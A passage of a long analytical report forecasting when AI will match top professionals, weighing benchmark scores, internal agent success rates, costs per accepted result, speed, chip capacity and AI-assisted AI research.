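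The date for matching an expert depends much more on the work. AI was close to that level on GDPval's self-contained tasks in 2025, but by July 2026 it had reached only 16% on the Remote Labor Index, where parity is around 50%. The odds implied by that score had risen about 7.5-fold in eight months. If that pace continued, AI would match the freelancers in early 2027, but at the MIT study's pace of 1.5-fold a year, it would take until mid-2030. The faster pace is due largely to one unusually good model and better scaffolding, so it may not last. The slower pace comes from brief written answers, which AI already did fairly well, and would be an abrupt slowdown for whole projects.

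None of these tests compares AI with the best people in a profession. If we assume, as a rough guide, that a top professional's work would match or beat an ordinary expert's nine times out of ten, an AI as good as that professional would need to score 90% against ordinary experts instead of 50%, which means odds nine times as high. At the recent pace on the Remote Labor Index, going from 50% to 90% would take nine months, so AI would reach 90% around October 2027. At the MIT pace, it would take more than five years, until late 2035.

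The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the true one surely varies between professions. A brilliant architect may outperform colleagues by more than a brilliant bookkeeper does. A higher figure would push both dates back, but the slower one by far more. For top-expert-level AI, GDPval's average matters less than the projects and fields where AI still fails almost every time.

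## Real work against test results, and which professions would come later

GDPval and the other tests of professional work use tasks that somebody chose and tidied up beforehand. AI companies can see how well their models handle untidy work because their own researchers now give tasks all day to agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on a computer without waiting for instructions. The success rates that OpenAI published for such tasks in September 2026 and again on 18 November are much lower than METR's benchmark would suggest.

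### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI estimates that success without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's method is looser than METR's. In the September post, OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. Those probably include a lot of work whose quality is hard to judge, where AI does worst in other tests, so the true success rates may be lower.

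OpenAI changed the method in November, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series. One reason for caution is that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one intervention from a researcher. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Since the success rate on tasks of less than a day was 35%, the system must either need help with these longer tasks or complete only some of them.

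Results also differ widely from the average depending on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with two figures from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), one for technical questions and one for building environments.

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
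| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An assistant that fails at half of its longer tasks can still be more useful than a colleague if it is quick and always available, so the poll provides little evidence about whether the agent could do the engineer's job alone.

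### Naam's gap between benchmarks and work

In November 2026, the writer and investor Ramez Naam converted these data into time horizons in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's. The Google figure comes from a single-period chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

Naam compared both with the horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of five points per doubling. The expected horizons were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, or roughly nine and six hours respectively. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high. Naam concluded that the benchmarks measure something real but are a bad guide to what AI can do at work, especially in AI research.

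Gaps of this size need not delay a forecast much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and Naam acknowledges that steady exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. His more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports him at 80% success but not at 50%. Suppose that a typical task in the two-to-four-hour group takes 2.8 hours and one in the four-to-eight-hour group takes 5.7. Fitting METR's equation to the two success rates for each month gives:

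| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Each row uses only two data points, and the 80% values are for tasks much shorter than those in either one. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. But the calculation shows how both sides can cite the same data, because agents got much better at long tasks, yet the fitted curve implies that they still fail at many short ones.

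Some of those failures may not be the agents' fault. Researchers sometimes ask for things that are ambiguous or impossible, and the tools that agents rely on break. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On October's curve, tasks with a 94% success rate are about eight times shorter than tasks with an 80% success rate. Naam's adjustment allows for such requests, and he says that uncertainty about its size doesn't change his conclusions much. Still, the 80% horizon is very sensitive to the assumed share of impossible tasks. The 50% horizon is less sensitive, and the gap at that level is smaller. October's 50% horizon of two and a quarter hours is about 18 times shorter than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

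Much of the remaining discrepancy could come from METR's use of generally skilled programmers instead of experts in the particular field. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the work, correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would reduce Naam's gaps from 33x and 41x to about 3x and 4x. Even if this explains the discrepancy, a forecast of AI that matches top experts still has to use the shorter horizon.

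Another reply is that researchers delegate harder work as models improve. In OpenAI's September data, they handed over more high-level and longer tasks during 2026. If the tasks within each time bracket also became harder, the success rates understate progress. But researchers could also have learned which requests fail and stopped making them, in which case the rates would overstate it. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the improvement. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would settle the question, but OpenAI's published figures cover whatever its staff happened to assign.

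Both of Naam's horizons also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. In that range, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in the horizon, so a model with a horizon 33 times shorter is not 33 times worse. But if OpenAI's tasks behaved the same way, a modest improvement in ability should have moved the 80% horizon through the range quickly, and it apparently didn't, which supports Naam's argument.

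The benchmark is also easier for AI than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists. A program must be able to score every answer, which discourages open-ended tasks. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks penalise a mistake. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's data has also been rising at a similar pace. But seven months of data from one company is too short a record to establish the trend at higher reliability, which an employer would need before handing over a job.

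### METR's tests of judgment

For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that require more judgment. One was the exercise in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

However, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The two findings are in tension, though perhaps an evaluation can meet a minimum standard and still be no use to researchers who have better ideas of their own. Such a judgment can't be extrapolated to a date, as a time horizon can. Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain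 difficult to establish.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a longer trial that found a similar weakness. Researchers who had written two unpublished papers set out the main questions behind them. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer those questions, and the researchers reviewed and rejected both of the agents' papers.

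The agents had more trouble pursuing ideas than coming up with them. They proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats to the existing findings instead of changing course. In both runs, the agents spent less than half of their budget for AI use.

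Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But they had spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually well qualified to see what the agents had missed. The agents failed at persisting and at judging what to do next. A test that supplies a precise goal and marks the result automatically would be unlikely to reveal these failures.

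### What would put one profession before another

Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR similarly warned in its November report on Anthropic that the roughly doubled pace of improvement there comes from an index of easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain.

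OpenAI's internal results show that ease of checking can't fully explain where AI succeeds. Engineers can test whether code for running a model works and how fast it is, but agents succeed at writing it only 25% of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Communication is harder to check than code. Those tasks may have been shorter, or the classifier more lenient, but the figures count against a simple rule that AI will master whatever a computer can check.

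A second influence is how much of the work leaves a record that a model can learn from. Often only the finished product is available, without the failures and discussions behind it. The record of a public contest to train a small language model faster lists 82 successful improvements. But two of the leading contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. A model trained on that record would learn what succeeded but much less about how to tell early that an idea will fail.

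Professions also differ in how much a newcomer has to learn from one employer or client, and in how much of the job is physical or legally reserved for people. Here is how four of them compare, on a general understanding of the work rather than a measurement of it:

| Profession | How soon the result is clear | What leaves a record | What people learn on the job | Physical and legal parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
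| Software engineer | Minutes for a test, years for a design | Code and the history of its changes | One company's systems | Almost none |
| Tax accountant | At once for arithmetic, years for an audit | Tax rules; clients' files are private | Each client's affairs | Signing returns, representing clients |
| Litigator | At once for a citation, months or years for a ruling | Many court filings; advice is confidential | Judges, opponents, clients | Licence, court appearances |
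| Research director | Often years | Published results, few abandoned ideas | The staff, the equipment, the field | Laboratory work in some fields |

AI will probably match software engineers before other professionals. Agents can run a program, read the error and try again hundreds of times, and AI developers have an obvious reason to improve the skill they use most. But the job involves more than a series of coding tasks. Gary Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. If AI matches engineers at writing programs in, say, 2028, it might still be worse than the best of them at deciding how to organise a large system so that others can change it five years later.

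AI could match tax accountants on ordinary cases soon afterwards, because the rules are written down and software can check the arithmetic. Finding out the facts is harder. A client may forget a foreign account or call a holiday a business trip, and the accountant has to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask about it. An AI can do that by email, but a test that provides all the documents at the start won't show whether it does. Mistakes can also stay hidden until an audit, so neither the AI nor its developer gets a quick correction. The best tax advisers are paid to handle unusual transactions where the law is unclear, and AI would take longer to match them than to match a good preparer of ordinary returns.

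The divide is even sharper in litigation. AI is well suited to searching documents and checking citations, but strategy gives less clear feedback, because most cases settle and a lost case may have been unwinnable. The opponent also responds to every move, which didn't happen in METR's original tasks. Lawyers learn which arguments a particular judge dislikes and when a frightened client should accept an offer, and confidentiality keeps most conversations with clients out of training data. AI may therefore match top litigators at drafting briefs years before it matches them at running a case.

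The research director is the hardest profession to place. A director's main job is to choose what to study, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. METR's judgment tasks and the two rejected papers suggest that AI is weak at making such choices. OpenAI's staff credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

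Newer models may be closing the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than expected on TasteVal, which is meant to measure judgment about experiments. He adds that the benchmark may instead measure experimental design and that the answers may have leaked. Users he surveyed reported that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what they want. A research director needs both abilities, and test scores reliably measure only the first.

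AI could match a director of AI research before it matches a litigator, because many AI experiments finish within days, and AI companies can record every decision their staff make and have a strong financial incentive to automate the work. It could take longer to match a director of cancer research, who has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. The order of professions is therefore rough, and the timing may vary as much within a profession as between two professions.

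Licensing rules and limits on who can appear in court delay the date when professionals lose work to AI, or when clients can buy that work from a machine, but not the date when AI matches top experts. An AI could be better than any barrister at working out what to say in court while the law still bars it from speaking there.

### Learning on the job and the last few per cent

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks the main obstacle is that models don't learn on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and leaves after a mistake. The next student gets written notes, but however good these are, no student ever practises. Patel thinks human employees are valuable largely because they pick up context and correct their own small failures over months.

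Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes from beginning to end, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. His date for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work, was 2032. He was sceptical of dates within a few years, but 2032 falls near the middle of the range from 2029 to 2035.

One answer is that AI may not need to learn as people do. It can read a company's entire archive before starting, and its developer can train the next version on records of its work, so every copy benefits from what one copy tried. The poll of OpenAI's researchers is some evidence that an assistant without human-like learning can be more useful than an experienced engineer. But those researchers gave the assistant context and caught its mistakes. Also, much of what the accountant and the litigator know about their clients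 was never written down, so the archive wouldn't include it.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in October 2025 that agents able to work like a real employee were about a decade away. He said they lacked continual learning and were poor at using computers and at handling anything besides text. He also expected reliability to take much longer than the demonstrations suggested. In self-driving, raising reliability from 90% to 99% took about as much work as reaching 90%, and so did each further "nine".

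His rule has a simple mathematical counterpart. At 90% success the odds are 9 to 1, and at 99% they are 99 to 1, an elevenfold increase. The next nine needs about another tenfold increase. If the odds grow by a constant factor each year, every nine after the first therefore takes about the same time. How long depends on the evidence one uses:

| Pace of improvement | Growth in the odds of success | Time from 90% to 99% |
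|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks, March to October 2026 | 2.9x in seven months | 16 months |
| Leading models in the MIT study of written tasks | 1.5x a year | almost six years |

Karpathy's estimate of a decade looks too long at the faster pace and about right at the slower one. Both rows are extrapolations, because neither source has measured success rates anywhere near 99%.

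The comparison with cars also sets too high a standard for most office work. A car has to react at once and a mistake can kill someone, whereas a colleague or a second AI can check a tax return before it is filed. For such work, 95% might be enough. The argument is stronger for tasks where a reviewer would have to repeat most of the work to find an error, such as a legal brief that omits a decisive precedent.

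### From ability to everyday use

OpenAI is close to a best case for rapid adoption, because its researchers understand the tools and can use new models before anyone else. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 worth by October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour shifts per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. Two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during busy periods.

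Use is very uneven even there. The heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the median. In the September data, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. OpenAI's researchers had quickly adopted agents for code and troubleshooting but still set the direction themselves.

Most employers are further from handing work over to AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to give up control. Besides habit, they have a practical reason for caution. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

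Suppose a task takes an employee three hours, and an agent does it correctly 46% of the time. The employee checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch. If checking takes half an hour, the average time per task falls to about two hours and seven minutes, a saving of nearly 30%. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is slightly more than three hours, so the employee would be faster without the agent. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the average would be one hour and 48 minutes even with the slower check. A company whose staff can check results quickly therefore saves time with a mediocre agent today, while a law firm whose partners must reread every case may sensibly wait for a much better one.

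## The conditions of speed and cost

An employer who uses an agent pays for its tokens and for the staff time spent checking its work and redoing failed tasks. Whether the total is less than a professional's pay can depend more on the agent's reliability than on the price of its tokens.

### What an accepted result costs

At launch, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Most of an agent's input is its own earlier work, because every step sends the history of the task through the model again. Model developers store this repeated text and charge much less for it. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At low thinking effort, stored input made up about 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost. Output made up less than 4% of the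 tokens but more than half of the cost.

These shares give a rough price for an hour of an agent's time. GPT-6 Astra writes about 54 tokens a second, according to measurements quoted in Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. At that speed, an hour of uninterrupted writing would produce about 194,000 tokens and cost just under $10. If output is half the total cost, as it was for Kimi K3, the hour costs about $20. Anthropic spent a similar amount, $22 per agent-hour, in an experiment with automated researchers, according to the forum post *Model size scaling в 2023-2031*. Few professionals cost so little, but an agent may get much more or much less done in an hour than a person.

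Suppose that an employer keeps running the agent until a result passes inspection. On average this takes one attempt divided by the success rate, so two attempts at 50%:

expected cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

This is optimistic, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same chance as the first. An agent that fails at a task once has often met something it can't do, and will fail again. A more cautious employer runs the agent once and gives the failures to a professional:

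expected cost = attempt + checking + (1 − success rate) × professional's cost

If a professional costs $100 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $800 without AI. In this example, checking the AI agent's work takes an hour.

| Success rate | $40 attempt, repeated until accepted | $40 attempt, then the professional | $4 attempt, then the professional | $400 attempt, then the professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
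| 50% | $280 | $540 | $504 | $900 |
| 80% | $175 | $300 | $264 | $660 |
| 95% | $147 | $180 | $144 | $540 |

If an attempt costs $40 and the professional takes over the failures, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% saves $240 per task. Making the tokens ten times cheaper saves only $36. Price matters more when attempts are expensive. If each attempt costs $400 and the success rate is 50%, the employer would do better without the agent.

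The second formula implies that the agent saves money only if an attempt and its check together cost less than the success rate times the professional's cost. On the Remote Labor Index, whose projects cost $633 on average, Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work 15.8% of the time, according to the Center for AI Safety. A client with projects like these would save money only if running the agent and checking the result cost less than $100.

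Mistakes that the checker misses can outweigh all other costs. Suppose it misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the client $10,000. If the AI succeeds on 80% of tasks, missed failures add an average of $200 per task, five times the $40 cost of an attempt. At 95% success, they add $50. Professionals make expensive mistakes too, so the comparison depends on the difference between the cost of their mistakes and the cost of the AI's.

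*Agent economics*, a forum post, argues that cheaper tokens can hardly extend the range of tasks worth giving to an agent. Its model starts from the idea that an agent's success rate halves with every additional stretch of work of a certain length, its half-life. The cost per success then grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost grows only in proportion. Leaving out the cost of checking, the agent is cheaper up to this length:

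longest worthwhile task = half-life × log₂(professional's hourly cost / agent's hourly cost)

An agent that costs a tenth as much per hour as a professional is worth using on tasks of up to 3.3 half-lives. Another tenfold price cut would double that limit, and so would doubling the half-life. The post therefore understates how much price matters, at least in this example. But improving reliability has been the faster way to raise the limit. The half-life in this model equals the 50% time horizon, which has been doubling about every four months on METR's software tasks, while a tenfold price cut for a given ability takes something like a year. The limit is also less sharp in practice, because success on METR's tasks falls more gradually with length than a constant half-life implies, and an employer can check long tasks partway through.

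### The hundredfold claim for GDPval

OpenAI has said that models can do GDPval's tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. These figures compare the model's running time and token costs with the expert's hours and pay. The experts averaged seven hours per task, so a model 100 times faster would need about four minutes.

But if checking takes an hour, a little less than GDPval's graders needed for each comparison, even a model that never failed would be only 6.5 times as fast as the expert. The best model in 2025 failed to win or tie on 52.4% of its work. If the expert has to redo that share, the average time rises to about 4.7 hours and the hundredfold speed advantage shrinks to 1.5-fold. At a 90% success rate, it would be fourfold. The cost saving is the same if the checker earns as much as the expert.

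This may be too harsh, because checking one document is easier than comparing two, and an expert can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. Patwardhan and colleagues studied a procedure in which the expert tries the model several times and then takes over, and found that it could save time and money. They couldn't get cost data for Claude, Gemini or Grok, so that analysis covers only OpenAI's models and leaves out the top scorer. The estimates of human time and cost are also approximate. The experts who wrote the tasks estimated the hours themselves, and the researchers priced those hours at the median wage for the occupation, which is probably less than people with 14 years' experience earn. None of these figures include the time it takes to prepare the complete brief that GDPval gives the model.

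### Falling prices and rising bills

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 1.7x to 1,000x a year. They differ mainly because they track different levels of ability. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected current and past prices for running models on benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell 5x to 10x a year overall, almost 32x for stronger models and 1.7x for the weakest. The 1,000x figure is the upper bound of an earlier study, and *The Price of Progress* found no overall rate close to it. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, gives a fall of 10x to 100x within 6 to 18 months. A tenfold fall works out to a little under 5x a year if it takes 18 months and 100x a year if it takes six.

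Part of the fall in cost comes from models that need fewer tokens. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million at its low reasoning setting. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3x, a rate of about 5x per year.

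Meanwhile, the best available performance has been getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* found that a significant part of the apparent progress on some benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Agents add to the cost because they work in many steps. Quartz (2026) cites a Stanford study in which agentic coding used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat.

The last few points on a benchmark can also be disproportionately expensive. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar environments, for $4,100, according to results quoted by Zvi. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for $1,500, so the last 1.8 points nearly tripled the cost. With different software connecting it to the test, Astra cost $24,200 and scored only 70.3%. The cost per task therefore depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra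 vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reaches the same conclusion from two reviews that disagreed about which model was cheaper.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure the price of a completed task at constant quality, the figure forecasters would most like to know. It multiplied each model's listed price by the number of output tokens the model used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted statistically for differences in quality. The result could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. All the token counts came from July and August 2026, but two thirds of the monthly observations applied them to earlier dates, so the index would have missed any fall in the number of tokens a model used over its life. The study also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had offered the lowest cost for their ability, so it provides little evidence against the falls of 5x to 10x.

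Those falls may not continue at the same pace for the most capable agents. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, and that below some size a model may be unable to act as a good general agent however well its developer trains it. Prices can also rise while costs fall. Demand for tokens has been growing faster than supply. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier models and ordinary users to move to smaller ones.

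### Ord's hourly rate for AI agents

Ord asked in December 2025 whether METR's time horizons were growing partly because developers and testers spent more on each task. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. An agent that uses $240 of tokens on a two-hour task therefore costs $120 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

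A chart published by METR shows how far each model's time horizon rises as spending on the task increases. Every curve eventually flattens. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses the chart to estimate each model's hourly cost. At the cheapest point on each curve, the cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The models cost far more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. The agents fail half the time at these lengths, so if a failed attempt is worthless, o3 cost $700 per hour of successful work.

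Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, models on METR's trend would be able to do tasks of a given length before anyone would want to pay for them to do so. Ord cautioned that the chart covers few models, that he didn't plot cost against release date, and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were apparently estimates based on o1, which could make them several times too high. Without those models, there would be little sign of agents costing as much as people.

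Epoch AI's main objection is that each model in the comparison was among the best when it came out, so the analysis shows what a new ability costs when it first appears, not a year later. Ord and Epoch can both be right. A forecaster needs Ord's figure to estimate what the first system to match top professionals will cost, and Epoch's to estimate how long that level of ability will stay expensive.

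### How long the first system might stay too expensive

The first AI system to match top professionals will probably cost more than they do. Developers can spend more on computation to improve a model's results, either by letting it think longer or by running several attempts and choosing the best. A system will therefore probably reach the professional standard at high cost before it can do so cheaply. Smaller models that imitate it can come only afterwards.

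If the first system costs some multiple of the human price, the wait until it costs the same is

waiting time in years = log(multiple) / log(yearly fall in price)

| First system's cost | Price falls 1.7x a year | 5x a year | 10x a year | 32x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the professional's | 2 years | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 4 years 4 months | 17 months | 12 months | 8 months |
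| 100 times | 8 years 8 months | 2 years 10 months | 2 years | 16 months |

Ord's highest figure, $350 for o3, is about three times the human engineer's rate, so if prices fell 5x to 10x a year, o3 would match that rate within six to eight months. A system that cost a hundred times as much as a professional would take two to three years. The 1.7x column shows a cautionary case. *The Price of Progress* found that rate only for the weakest models, but prices would fall at roughly that rate if only hardware and energy efficiency improved.

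Greenblatt's definition of TED-AI allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. AI would reach that level exactly a year before it matched a person's cost if prices fall 5x annually, and about eight months before if they fall 10x. A forecast under his definition can therefore be most of a year too early for AI that is actually cheaper than a person. Requiring AI to be cheaper probably adds months or a year or two to the date, unless the first system is extraordinarily expensive or progress in efficiency stalls. It could also add nothing if reliability is the last requirement AI meets, because AI may already be cheap by then. In that case, the reduction in checking and rework would matter more than the price of tokens.

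### Fast writing and slow work

AI's speed advantage is largest for plain writing. At the usual three quarters of a word per token, GPT-6 Astra writes about 40 words a second (54 tokens) and Claude Fable 5.1 about 50 (68 tokens), far faster than anyone types. But a model also has to write out much of its thinking, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts human thinking at about 10 words a second. On that estimate, current flagship models think four or five times as fast as people. It projected 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 100 times in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*.

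AI is much slower when it uses a computer through its screen. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on desktop tasks such as filling in forms and updating records. In OpenAI's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) reported that agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people on the original OSWorld, and concluded that AI was no faster than people at this kind of work and might be slower.

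OpenAI charges twice the price for a fast mode that runs Astra up to twice as fast. It charges more because a chip produces more tokens in total when it serves many agents at once, but each agent then gets its answers more slowly. Artificial Analysis measures this trade-off for different systems. A forecast that assumes both the highest speed and the lowest price therefore assumes two incompatible ways of running the same chips.

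Some parts of a job take as long for an AI as for a person. A trial run of a new factory process lasts as long as the process does, and a client who is on holiday this week won't answer until next week. Suppose a project takes a professional ten days, two of which are spent waiting. An AI that does the other eight days' work ten times as fast finishes the project in 2.8 days. At a hundred times as fast, it finishes in about 2.1 days, less than a day sooner. If five of the ten days are spent waiting, no AI can finish the project more than twice as fast as the professional, and twice as fast is the minimum speed Greenblatt sets for TED-AI.

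Whether waiting should count against the AI depends on the purpose of the forecast. Waiting adds little to the costs of a law firm with a hundred cases, because idle agents use no tokens and the firm can move them to another case while a court deliberates. But it may take up most of the time needed to get a particular drug approved or a particular case settled. AI could avoid some of the waiting by running experiments in parallel or predicting their results, though a five-year follow-up of patients would still take five years.

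### How many copies the chips could run

A system that matches top professionals would change little if only a thousand copies could run at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production. They projected how many chips could be made with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can serve, which gave 33 to 171 million agents using today's frontier models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

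The totals exceed the number of knowledge workers in the United States, about 100 million, but only if every chip runs agents. Companies also need chips for training, experiments and other products. If a fifth of the capacity went to agents, the frontier models would supply the hours of 28 to 140 million workers. Installing the chips in data centres may also take longer than making them.

Counting agents' hours understates how much work they can supply if each agent works faster than a person. 01.me estimated in March 2026 that 6.8 million agents could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people, assuming the agents write 10 to 100 times as fast. Agents had no such speed advantage in work done through a computer's screen, so the estimate doesn't apply there.

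The first system to match top professionals may also need much more computing power per copy. If it needed ten times as much as today's frontier models, a fifth of the chips would supply only as many working hours as 3 to 14 million people. AI companies would sell those hours to whoever gained most from them, so the price could stay near what the best-paid professionals charge even if running a copy cost much less.

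New chips would relieve such a shortage fairly soon. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its peak computing power grew only 2.6x. Agents depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips, both of which Nvidia's newer designs greatly improved. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, reports that Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200, but its successor should serve only 2.2 times as many as the GB300. Epoch therefore expects slower growth. The capacity figures come from a model of the hardware, and in one test a GB300 delivered about half of what the model predicted.

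Making up for a tenfold increase in computing power per copy would take 18 months at growth of 4.6x a year, or 23 months at 3.3x, the yearly growth in the agent capacity of newly sold chips. More efficient models would shorten this time, because each chip could then run more copies.

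## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies can use some of the agents their chips can run to develop the next model, rather than renting them all out. If that model is better at research than the last, its successor arrives sooner, and the cycle repeats. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, though a research note from METR (2026) lists definitions ranging from any help AI gives its own developers to fully autonomous growth.

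If AI greatly speeds up AI research, extrapolating the trends in algorithms and time horizons will underestimate progress over the next few years. But developers were already using AI during the period those trends cover, so the trends include some of its effect. A forecaster who adds the full effect of today's AI help to the recent pace counts part of it twice.

### From faster coding to faster progress

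People quote three quite different numbers for how much AI speeds up AI research. Coding uplift covers only programming. Labour uplift covers everything researchers do, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. The speed-up of capability progress is how much faster the models improve, and it is the smallest of the three.

Suppose coding is half of the work and AI makes it ten times faster. In a ten-day project, the five days of coding would shrink to half a day, while the other five days of work would stay the same. The project would take five and a half days, so the researcher would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed.

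Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows an equation from Greenblatt for this:

speed of algorithmic progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same research compute, researchers who are 1.8 times as fast improve algorithms only 1.4 times as fast. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms supplied a little over half of recent capability gains, and training compute supplied the rest. If algorithms' share is half, capability improves 1.2 times as fast.

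| What speeds up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Coding | 10x |
| All research labour | 1.8x |
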